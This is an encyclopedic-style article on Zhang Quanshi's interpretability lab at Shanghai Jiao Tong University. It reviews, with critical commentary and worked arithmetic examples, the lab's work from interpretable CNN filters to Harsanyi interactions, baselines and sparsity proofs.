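# Zhang Quanshi's interpretability lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

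## Zhang Quanshi, his lab and its early work

Zhang Quanshi, who publishes in English as Quanshi Zhang, leads a lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that looks for a mathematical theory of what deep neural networks encode. The lab claims that a small number of "interactions" account for a network's output on a given input. An interaction is the numerical effect of a group of input parts, such as words or image patches. The lab also claims that people can treat these interactions as symbolic patterns the network has learned.

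A deep neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so nobody can tell from the code why it gave a particular answer. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain such a network after training, without altering it. Their most familiar product is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The standing worry about all such explanations is whether they are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computes rather than merely looking sensible to a person. A heat map that highlights a dog's face may persuade a viewer even if the network relied on the lawn behind the dog.

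Zhang's early work dealt mostly with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Each layer of a CNN contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image, or across the output of the layer below, and records how strongly it responds at each position in a grid called a feature map. Filters in low layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in high layers to larger shapes such as heads. Working out what a filter represents is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a network through its internal parts, such as neurons, features and circuits. Zhang started close to that branch and later moved towards explaining a network's outputs in terms of its inputs.

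### Career and lab

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in machine intelligence at Peking University in 2009, then a master's degree (2011) and a doctorate (2014) at the University of Tokyo. The short biography *Quanshi Zhang* names Ryosuke Shibasaki as his supervisor in Tokyo and Zhu Song-Chun as his supervisor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Zhang became a postdoctoral associate in 2014. Zhu worked on And-Or graphs, which describe an object as a hierarchy of parts with alternative appearances for each part, and Zhang's papers from those years take the same approach to images.

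Zhang moved to Shanghai during 2018. His papers still listed his affiliation as UCLA in February of that year, but by December they listed Shanghai Jiao Tong. An undated profile by the university's John Hopcroft Center, *Quanshi Zhang*, lists him as a tenure-track associate professor. Its publication list stops at 2018, but Zhang's own biography, also undated, gives the same rank. The biography names his group as the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, and the group uses the same name on GitHub, where it publishes its code.

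Zhang is usually the last author on the lab's papers, and others lead the work. Liang Ruofan and Li Tianlin led the study of what two networks have in common, Cheng Xu led the study of distillation, and Ren Jie led the study of feature complexity. Xiang Liyao and Zhang Hao led the work on privacy. Zhou Huilin, who joined as a doctoral candidate, and Ren Qihan and Zhang Junpeng belong to the later period, when the lab worked on interactions. Zhang Quanshi also kept publishing with Zhu and the UCLA statistician Wu Ying Nian.

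### Tying filters to object parts

In an ordinary CNN, one high-layer filter may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat, so nobody can say what the filter represents. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018, Zhang, Wu and Zhu introduced a training method meant to prevent this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the extended account in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019).

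Their method adds a second training objective, a "filter loss", to every filter in the top layers. Suppose the feature map is a grid of n × n positions. For each position μ the method defines a template, a grid of the same size that has its highest value at μ and falls to negative values further away. One more template is negative everywhere and stands for images in which the part is absent. The fit between a feature map x and a template T is exp[tr(x·T)], normalized over the images, so it is high when the filter responds near the template's peak and nowhere else. The loss is then

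Loss = −MI(X; Ω),

the negative mutual information between the feature maps X and the set of templates Ω. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Training that lowers this loss makes each feature map point clearly to one template, and a map can do so only if it has a single peak or no peak at all.

Zhang and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the loss splits into two uncertainties, one about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and one about where in the image the part lies. The program assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, and nobody has to label parts. A "mask layer" finds the filter's strongest response and uses the template centred there to remove responses far from the peak before passing the map on.

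Zhang and his co-authors scored each filter by how often its strongest responses overlapped the labelled part it matched best. With VGG-16, a widely used CNN, the average score over six kinds of animal rose from 0.495 to 0.770. When they named the filters of a cat classifier by hand, they found that about 56% responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the filter loss. The paper also reports "location instability", which measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image, as a fraction of the image diagonal. For VGG-16 on the same animals, instability was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.094 with the mask layer alone, and 0.096 with both mask and loss, so the mask accounted for the improvement in that comparison. The loss did affect responses before masking, with 57% of the activation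 falling inside the template's positive region, against 37% without the loss. But the loss trains the network for nearly that same quantity. In the first of the modified layers, the loss reduced instability only from 0.134 to 0.126. The method also assumes one object per image and does not suit textures. Its effect on accuracy was mixed, with some decrease when the network had to recognize a single category and some increase when it had to tell several apart.

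The explanatory graph leaves the network unchanged and separates the mixture afterwards. Zhang, Wu, Zhu and two co-authors presented it in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), published at the AI conference AAAI in 2018. Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended it in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018). They assume that if one peak on a feature map marks a real part of a horse, other filters will mark the neighbouring parts, and that the distances between these peaks will stay roughly constant across horses, while peaks caused by background noise will not keep such distances.

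The algorithm begins at the top convolutional layer and works down. It gives each filter a fixed number of nodes (20 or 40 in VGG-16, depending on the layer), each a candidate part pattern. It treats the responses on the feature map as points drawn from a mixture of bell curves, one per node, with an extra component to absorb noise. Below the top layer, the centre of a node's curve varies from image to image, and the algorithm predicts it from the positions of 15 related nodes in the layer above, plus a learned displacement for each. The algorithm assigns responses to nodes, then adjusts the displacements and the choice of related nodes, and repeats these two steps 20 times before moving to the next layer down. At the end, a filter that responded to both head and neck has separate nodes for each.

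On a standard set of bird photographs, location instability for VGG-16 fell from 0.1398 for raw filters to 0.0638 for graph nodes. Some of that drop is built in, because the algorithm selects patterns whose distances to other patterns hold steady. A transfer test gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the nodes to find named body parts in new bird images from very few labelled examples, and their average error was 0.086 in normalized distance, against 0.233 for the best competing method. Across six kinds of animal in another dataset, the lead was smaller, 0.177 against 0.244, and a competing method did better on cows.

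Zhang and his supervisor covered both methods in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), a survey they wrote at the end of Zhang's time at UCLA. They argued that networks had become more accurate but less interpretable, and that restoring interpretability would be useful in practice because people could debug a network at the semantic level and teach it new tasks with very few labels. They also argued that good test results do not show that a network has learned the right thing. Their example was a CNN that classified whether a person in an image was wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth or pasting in another one barely changed the CNN's score, because it relied on features that tend to accompany lipstick, such as the look of the eyes.

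Zhang and Zhu expected the future to lie in "middle-to-end" learning, in which people correct and extend a network through its interpretable middle layers. The lab did not focus mainly on this, and instead took up a gap also noted in the survey, that very few studies had addressed how to measure interpretability.

### From pictures to measurements

The first step was to compare networks with each other. In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) took two networks trained for the same task and tried to reconstruct one network's features at some layer from the other's. The parts of the features that a linear map can reconstruct are consistent at order 0, those that need k nonlinear layers are consistent at order k, and the remainder is inconsistent. The procedure needs no labels and no human judgement of what a feature looks like, so it can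 run on any pair of networks.

Liang and colleagues found that networks can differ greatly even when they share an architecture and training data. When two copies of ResNet-34 started from different random weights, about 78% of the variance in the last convolutional layer was inconsistent between them, compared with about 12% for the shallower AlexNet. They attributed the difference to overfitting, since the deeper network was trained on only a modest set of bird photographs.

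They also proposed that inconsistent features are unreliable. To test this, they took the features of a weak network, AlexNet, and removed everything that could not be reconstructed from the features of a stronger one, ResNet-34. A classifier on the cleaned features reached 65.6% accuracy, against 60.3% on the raw ones. But the cleaned features are computed from ResNet-34's features, so the gain may come from using a better network. In a fairer test, which paired two networks of the same architecture, the gains were mostly one to three percentage points, and the researchers call the improvement slight.

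In knowledge distillation, engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network, and the student often performs better than a network trained on the raw data alone. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) investigated why in the next study, *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, by counting what a network had learned. They measured how much random noise each small square of an image can take before the features at a given layer change by more than a set amount. The network has discarded the information in a square that tolerates a lot of noise, while a square that tolerates clearly less than the average background square counts as one "visual concept". The follow-up, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), calls these units "knowledge points".

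The noise measure built on earlier work, including a 2019 paper on language models that Zhang wrote with Microsoft Research Asia. Jiqizhixin's introduction to that paper appeared on a Chinese technology site as *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模* ("The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling"), a title that describes the lab's direction in these years fairly well.

Cheng and colleagues hypothesized that distillation makes a network learn more concepts, learn them at the same time rather than one after another, and take fewer "detours", which are concepts picked up early and dropped later. With a teacher that had learned from scratch, a VGG-16 student had 29.57 concepts in its first fully connected layer on bird images, against 22.50 for a network without a teacher. In the same layer on mammal photographs, the student had slightly fewer, 35.98 against 36.47. The paper's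 larger gaps come from teachers that had first trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, so their students drew indirectly on far more data than the networks without a teacher. With ResNet-152, the deepest network in the study, the student had slightly fewer concepts than the untaught network in all three layers on the bird images. The first hypothesis therefore holds for some architectures but not for all.

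Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, turned from how many features a network has to how complicated they are. They define a feature component as having complexity l if a network with l nonlinear layers can compute it and one with l − 1 cannot. To find the components they train a series of imitator networks of growing depth to reproduce the same feature f(x). The difference between the outputs of two successive imitators is the component at that level, which gives

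f(x) = c⁽¹⁾(x) + c⁽²⁾(x) + … + c⁽ᴸ⁾(x) + Δf,

where Δf is whatever the deepest imitator missed. In practice the imitators had 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 nonlinear layers, so the levels are coarse. The simple components mostly showed the general shape of an object, the complex ones fine detail and noise.

Ren and colleagues then split the components again, into those that other networks also learn and those they do not, and summarized each network in eight numbers. A linear model used these numbers to predict test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a mean error of 2.73 percentage points. Actual accuracies ranged from about 29% to 73%. The prediction is good, but the eight numbers may partly reflect training-set size. The 25 networks differed mainly in depth and in the number of training images, from 200 to 5,000, and the team had found that more training images make features more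 reliable. On the bird images, each fit used only eleven networks, which is very few for eight inputs.

In the same years, Zhang also worked on two side projects on privacy. *Interpretable Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Privacy Protection* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a phone rotates features by a secret angle in the complex plane before sending them to a cloud server. With ResNet-20, the classification error stayed near 11%, while an attacker's error in reconstructing the image rose from 0.0906 to 0.2664. *Deep Quaternion Features for Privacy Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the complex numbers with quaternions, which have four components instead of two.

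The lab also used quaternions for 3D point clouds, the sets of surface points that laser scanners produce. *3D-Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks* (2019) describes networks whose features rotate with the object. *Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) introduces five metrics for measuring what parts of an architecture contribute. *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (2021) identifies sensitivity to rotation as the main weakness of most networks that process point clouds.

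### The case for provable foundations

Each of these measures defined a network's knowledge differently, as a reconstructible feature, a noise-sensitive square, or a component of a certain depth. Cheng and colleagues had already argued that a metric should not only give plausible results but also connect to established mathematical theory and allow fair comparison between layers and between networks. Zhang had made a similar demand even earlier, in the 2018 survey, objecting to one popular way of turning features back into pictures because the mathematics does not ensure that the picture reflects what the CNN represents.

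Game theory offered a possible foundation. Ren and colleagues had used the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result fairly among contributors, to credit each feature component with its share of the training result. By 2021, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list of Zhang's publications, *Paper Publications*, included papers on Shapley interactions and on a game-theoretic view of dropout, a common training technique.

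Zhang now holds that mathematical proof can answer the old doubt about whether explanations are faithful. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, with Zhang as last author, concede a "long disappointing view" of post-hoc explanation but reply that a series of theorems now shows that a small set of interactions faithfully represents a network's inference on a given input. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the proven properties "mathematically guarantee" faithfulness. Zhou Huilin, Ren Qihan, Zhang Junpeng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, ask whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation of a network, and use them to study how networks change during training.

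The lab's guarantee that interactions add up correctly makes them "faithful" only in the sense that they match the outputs a network gives when parts of its input are present or masked. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability could fully accept that guarantee and still want to know whether anything inside the network corresponds to an interaction.

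## How the lab splits a network's output into interactions

The researchers compute interactions only from a network's outputs. They run the network many times on one input, masking different parts each time, and do arithmetic on the resulting scores.

The lab first chooses which parts of the input to treat as units, or input variables. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use ten words or phrases for language models, ten patches for image classifiers and nine regions for 3D point clouds. They pick the phrases by hand. For images, they divide an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and use the ten with the strongest average activation as variables. The other fifteen blocks stay visible in every run, so the interactions describe what the ten blocks add to the rest of the picture.

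Next they need a single number v to represent the output. They usually use the log odds of the right answer, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the network assigns to it. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.50, and log odds of 2 mean about 0.88. The choice of scale affects the size of the interactions. Suppose two words each raise the log odds by 1 and together raise them from 0 to 2. The words do not interact on that scale. In probabilities, the scores are 0.50 with neither word, 0.73 with either one alone and 0.88 with both, which gives an interaction of about −0.08.

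The researchers then mask the variables in every possible combination. Write x_T for the masked sample in which only the variables in the set T are present, while baseline values replace all the others. With n variables there are 2^n such samples. The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the order of the interaction. The alternating signs subtract everything that smaller groups within S already account for. What remains is the effect that appears only when all of S is present, which is why the lab calls it an AND interaction. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the quantity in 1963, in a paper on bargaining among n players, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend.

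### A worked example

Wang, Qin and colleagues at Tongji University, outside Zhang's lab, illustrate the method with the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). A language model has to complete "I am a green hand means that I am a" with "beginner". The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

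| Words present | Score v | Interaction of exactly those words |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The last entry is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, so most of the score of 2.0 depends on the two words appearing together.

A Shapley value reduces this to one number per word, the average of what the word adds over all the orders in which the words could appear. "Green" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.05. The same calculation gives 0.95 for "hand". Splitting the interaction equally between the two words gives the same values, since 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. Harsanyi proved the general rule that a variable's Shapley value is the sum of I(S)/|S| over all the sets S that contain it. The example also shows why the lab prefers interactions to attributions. A very different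 network, in which the two words contributed 1.05 and 0.95 independently, would have the same Shapley values.

### Universal matching

The interactions add back up to the network's output on every masked sample:

v(x_T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S), for every set T.

The lab calls this universal matching. Substituting the definition of I(S) into the right-hand side shows why it holds. The score of any set smaller than T appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels, and only v(x_T) is left.

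That argument holds for any set of scores, whether they come from a trained network, an untrained one, or a die rolled for each row of the table above. The formula converts 2^n scores into 2^n interactions without losing information. Mathematicians call this conversion the Möbius transform, a link that *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) draws in a comparison of game-theoretic methods. Probabilities would also match exactly, so the score doesn't have to be unbounded like the log odds, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

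*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) defines a measure of AND interactions as faithful if and only if the interactions add up to the network's output on every masked version of the input. It cites a proof that Harsanyi's measure is the only one that meets this definition. The proof is correct, but the uniqueness is not surprising, since 2^n independent equations fix 2^n unknowns. Wang and colleagues infer from the match that a set of interactions can equivalently explain a language model's "inference logic". Matching alone does not support that, since a plain list of the 2^n output scores would match too. The lab also makes a separate, empirical claim that a small share of the interactions accounts for nearly all of the network's output.

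### Adding OR interactions

Some simple behaviour takes many AND interactions to describe. Suppose a score is 1 whenever at least one of three words is present and 0 when all three are masked. Describing this rule takes seven interactions: +1 for each word alone, −1 for each pair to correct for double counting, and +1 for the triple because the pairs subtract too much.

Li and Zhang's own example is a film review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a negative opinion. They therefore add OR interactions, which contribute their effect when at least one variable in the set is present. For a non-empty set S, with N the set of all variables,

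I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}).

This is Harsanyi's formula with the present and masked variables swapped and the sign reversed, so the lab calls it a special form of the Harsanyi dividend in *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024). The three-word rule now needs only one OR effect, of +1. But a pure AND of three words needs seven OR effects.

OR effects alone can also match the network's output on every masked sample. The invented scores for "green hand" split into OR effects of 1.9 for "green", 1.8 for "hand" and −1.7 for the pair. The same scores can therefore give a strong positive AND interaction or a strong negative OR interaction, depending on which form the researcher picks.

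Li and Zhang let an optimizer decide. They divide the score of each masked sample into two parts,

v_and = 0.5v + γ and v_or = 0.5v − γ,

then compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. There is a separate γ for each of the 2^n masked samples. The two parts always sum to v, so matching holds whatever γ is, and the optimizer can choose the values that minimize the total absolute effect, Σ|I_and(S)| + Σ|I_or(S)|. In the three-word case, γ = 0 gives a total of 4: seven AND effects of size 0.5 and one OR effect of 0.5. Setting γ = −0.5v moves everything to the OR side and brings the total down to 1.

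More than one split can have the smallest total absolute effect. For "green hand", the AND interactions in the table have a total of 2.0, which is the minimum. Another split has the same total, with 0.1 for "green" alone and, for the pair, an OR effect of 0.1 and an AND effect of 1.8. The difference between the splits is small here, but nothing in the network's outputs favours one over the other. The lab concedes the general problem in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), which describes the variety of possible interactions as "ubiquitous and unavoidable" in real applications.

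In practice, the lab also accepts a close match instead of an exact one, because small fluctuations in the output can produce spurious interactions, especially high-order ones. Li and Zhang allow each score to shift by up to 5% of the difference between the full input's score and the fully masked input's. Zhang, Ren and Lou instead require a match within 2% of the average difference. This tolerance lets the optimizer remove small effects.

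### Other ways to share out the same effects

The Harsanyi interaction is one of several measures of interaction. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, adds the Harsanyi interaction of a set T to a share of the Harsanyi interaction of every larger set that contains T. The share is 1/(k + 1) when the larger set has k extra variables. This averages over contexts, so the index measures how much a group matters when other variables are present. The lab's papers from 2020 to 2022 used a pairwise version, sorted by context order, which is the number of other variables present.

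Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal proposed a different rule in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). The user first picks a maximum order k. The rule leaves the Harsanyi interactions of sets with fewer than k variables unchanged, divides all higher-order interactions among the sets of exactly k variables, and assigns nothing to larger sets. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) likens the top order to the remainder term of a Taylor series.

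An invented case makes the differences visible. Let the words "take", "it" and "easy" have a joint effect of 1.2 and no other effects.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | All three | Total | Axioms it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, anonymity, recursion, interaction distribution |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | linearity, dummy, symmetry, recursion |
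| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, interaction distribution |

Efficiency means that the interactions sum to the output. The Shapley interaction index fails this once it covers more than single variables, as Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar point out in *Faith-Shap* (2022). Linearity means that adding two models' outputs adds their interactions. Under the dummy axiom, a variable that always contributes the same fixed amount interacts with nothing, and under symmetry, interchangeable variables get equal treatment. Anonymity means that relabelling the variables changes nothing. Recursion defines the interaction of S with one more variable as the interaction of S when that variable is present minus the interaction of S when it is absent. Interaction distribution prevents a pure effect of one group from being assigned to smaller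 groups, though Shapley-Taylor has to make an exception at its top order.

The lab proves all seven properties for the Harsanyi interaction in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021). *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) argues that the Harsanyi interaction explains the "elementary mechanism" of the other indices, since each is a weighted sum of Harsanyi interactions. But one can also recover every Harsanyi interaction from at least one of those indices, the Shapley interaction index, given its values for all sets. The better argument for the Harsanyi interaction is that its values add up to the output and that it assigns the joint effect of three words to that set of three words. The Shapley-Taylor index has the same advantages when k equals n, because the two are then identical.

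### Fourteen attribution methods in one framework

If Shapley values are one way to divide interactions among variables, other attribution methods may be too. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that this is so for fourteen of them. They start from a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point, here the baseline input b. One term for a face might be

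c · (x_eye − b_eye)² · (x_nose − b_nose) · (x_mouth − b_mouth).

Masking the nose sets x_nose equal to b_nose, which makes the whole term zero, so the term behaves exactly like an AND interaction. Deng and colleagues add up all the terms that involve the same set of variables and prove that the sum equals the set's Harsanyi interaction.

Each attribution method is then a rule for dividing these sums. For example, a classifier for study rooms might compute its score as 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, which is 5 when all three objects are in the picture. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 plus a third of the joint effect, about 3.67, and gives the desk and the lamp about 0.67 each. Occlusion-1, which masks one variable and records the drop in the output, gives the book 5 and the other two 2 each. These add up to 9 instead of 5 because the method counts the joint effect three times. Gradient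 × Input multiplies each variable by the slope of the output, and in this framework it keeps only one first-order term and ignores interactions.

Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair division. A variable's independent effect should go entirely to that variable, a joint effect should go only to the variables involved, and the shares of a joint effect should add up to the whole. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale meet all three, but they can still disagree. In the face example, Integrated Gradients divides the term according to the exponents, giving half to the eye and a quarter each to the nose and mouth, while the Shapley value gives each a third. The conditions therefore rule out double counting but don't determine a single correct attribution. The proof needs a smooth function, and many networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner, so Deng and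 colleagues analyse a smoothed version as a guide to the real one.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a new kind of network designed to compute Shapley values. Each hidden unit responds only when every variable in its set is present, and the output is a weighted sum of the units. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among its variables gives exact Shapley values in a single run, but only for networks built this way.

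### The choice of baseline

All these numbers depend on the value that replaces a masked variable. A game can be played without one of its players, but a network needs some value at every position. A black or grey square covering part of a photograph is still input and can affect the network's output.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) works through a small example in which the output is w·(p − 2)·(q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, setting either variable to its baseline makes the output zero, so the only interaction is between p and q. It has size w, and each variable has a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 and 1, the formula gives 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, and the Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. Universal matching holds in both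 cases, so it cannot be used to tell which baselines are wrong.

Ren and colleagues also prove that m wrong baseline values can turn one pattern of this kind into as many as 2^m. They therefore define the best baseline values as the ones that leave the fewest salient interactions. Counting interactions for every candidate would take far too long, so they use gradient descent to find baseline values that reduce low-order effects. They reason that wrong baselines break one high-order pattern into many low-order ones.

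On 100 artificial functions with known answers, the method found the right baseline value about 98% of the time. On functions from other researchers' earlier work, it was right for 87% to 92% of the variables. For real images, the team added the effects that remained after masking to the new ones masking created, then divided the total by the original effects. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was 0.12 with learned baselines, 0.40 with the best alternative and 0.66 with zeros. These figures come from only 20 images, and lower total effects give a better score, which is close to what the baselines were trained to achieve. The team also started from adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to fool a network, and checked whether the learned values moved back towards the original images. For one network on handwritten digits, the distance to the originals fell from 2.33 to 0.43, but on CIFAR-10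 it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11.

Ren and colleagues defend their result on income data partly on the grounds that it ranks occupation above marital status, which they find "somewhat consistent with our life experience". This defense appeals to plausibility, the standard that mathematical guarantees were supposed to replace. The method also risks circularity, because if researchers choose baselines that make interactions few, the small number of interactions is not purely a discovery about the network.

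Work outside the lab casts doubt on whether a replacement can be neutral. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a BERT language model that had classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. A common approach replaces missing words with others that fit the context. But "plot is fun but brief" had a 3% probability of being negative, while "practice is fun but brief" had 51%, so the replacement itself added evidence. Random replacements ignore the links between words and often misranked "plot" and "but" as well. Lu concludes that none of the common baselines is more broadly applicable than the others, and proposes replacements that leave the prediction where it would be with no information. This goal differs from the lab's, and a baseline that minimizes the number of interactions need not meet it.

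Researchers who use interactions also have no standard way to mask inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou replace a word's internal vector with a baseline vector, and they mask part of a point cloud by moving its points to the centre of the object. Wang and colleagues replace the word with a special mask token and state that this adds no artificial signal. That assumption needs testing, because their GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models learned to continue ordinary text, not to read text with words masked out.

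### The cost of masking everything

Ten variables require 2^10 = 1,024 runs of the network, which is easy, but 25 require more than 33 million, which Zhang, Ren and Lou call intractable. To cover a whole image, they merged neighbouring blocks to get down to 13 variables and 8,192 runs. A 100-word paragraph would need about 10^30 runs if each word were a variable.

The lab limits the computation mainly by keeping n small. In a study of fine-tuning, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report computation times of 30 to 50 seconds per input and argue that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough to capture how a language model reaches its answer. They also cite faster algorithms from other groups, including the Sparse Möbius Transform, which requires a number of steps proportional to nK log n if only K interactions are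 salient.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) instead run the network on a sample of masked inputs, train a simpler model made of decision trees to imitate its scores, and calculate interactions exactly from the trees. They explained one image-and-text model with 2,048 runs, and the method works with thousands of variables. However, the calculated interactions are those of the simpler model, and correcting them against the real network becomes less reliable as the order of the interactions rises. The lab also cannot use the output of algorithms that assume few salient interactions to test that assumption.

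## The claim that networks rely on a few symbolic patterns

Universal matching holds for any list of scores, so the lab's larger claim depends on sparsity, the finding that only a small share of possible interactions are salient. An input with ten variables has 1,024 possible AND interactions. If a few dozen of them nearly reproduce the network's output on every masked sample, the lab regards those few dozen as patterns the network has learned.

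The lab calls interactions "symbolic" in a narrow sense, because each one is either on or off and involves a definite set of words or image parts, and the salient ones are few enough to list. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define symbolic concepts as "sparse primitive inference patterns" and set aside what a concept is in cognitive science. Other researchers often mean more by the word. *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's 2026 review of 273 studies, counts rules, programs, logic statements and ontologies as symbolic. An interaction has a logical trigger, but its effect is only a number added to a score, and interactions don't build on one another as steps in a proof do.

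### The two proofs

Ren and colleagues derive sparsity from three conditions. Here, ū(m) is the average output over all masked samples with exactly m variables present, minus the output when all variables are masked.

1. No interaction exceeds some maximum order, which is smaller than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m grows, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
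3. For any m′ smaller than m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant. With p = 1, hiding half of the visible variables costs at most half of the average output.

They then prove a limit on R⁽ᵏ⁾, the number of salient interactions of order k:

R⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ ū(1) / (τ·|η⁽ᵏ⁾|) × |λ⁽ᵏ⁾·n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n|.

Here τ is the threshold for a salient interaction, λ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a coefficient between −1 and 1, and δ is a correction to the exponent that depends on the network. The term η⁽ᵏ⁾ is the sum of all order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is close to 0 when positive and negative effects cancel out.

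The first condition rules out every interaction above the maximum order. Up to that order, the other two conditions restrict only the net effect of each order, because the averages ū(m) depend only on these net effects. Dividing the net effect by η⁽ᵏ⁾ gives the total of the absolute effects, and dividing that total by τ gives the largest number of salient effects it could include.

An invented network with eight variables shows how much depends on η⁽ᵏ⁾. Each variable alone adds 1. Each of the 246 groups of two to seven variables has an effect of +1 or −1, with equal numbers of both at every size, and the full set of eight has no effect. The effects of the larger groups cancel out in the averages, so ū(m) = m and all three conditions hold, with p = 1. Yet 254 of the 255 possible interactions are equally strong. The theorem still holds, because η⁽ᵏ⁾ is 0 for the larger groups, which makes the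 limit infinite. But the three conditions don't produce sparsity unless cancellation is also limited, which researchers have to measure in real networks.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as variables. They counted an interaction as salient if it was more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5.

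| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Salient interactions (average) | Calculated limit (average) | Salient interactions where condition 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 | 79.7 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 | 65.9 |

The actual counts are far below the limits. They are also fairly low for sentences that violate the second condition, so the theorem can't be the full explanation. The first condition had almost no effect here because the team set the maximum order to nine, which rules out only one of the 1,024 interactions.

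Ren and colleagues also describe functions whose interactions are not sparse. One determines whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, which depends on every digit. They consider this task untypical of classification. Another is an OR over many variables, such as many blue patches that each indicate sky, when described using only AND interactions.

Zhang and colleagues published a second version of the argument in August 2026. It covers OR interactions as well and needs only two criteria. The average output must rise as more variables are shown, and it must rise smoothly, meaning that the gain from one more variable changes by at most C/n from one step to the next, for some constant C. The maximum number of salient interactions is then

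U = M/(ηε).

The tolerance ε is both the threshold for a salient interaction and the largest error allowed when matching an output. M is the smallest total that reproduces the average outputs to within ε, where the total is the sum of the absolute values of the net AND effect and the net OR effect of each order. The factor η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total absolute effect that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel.

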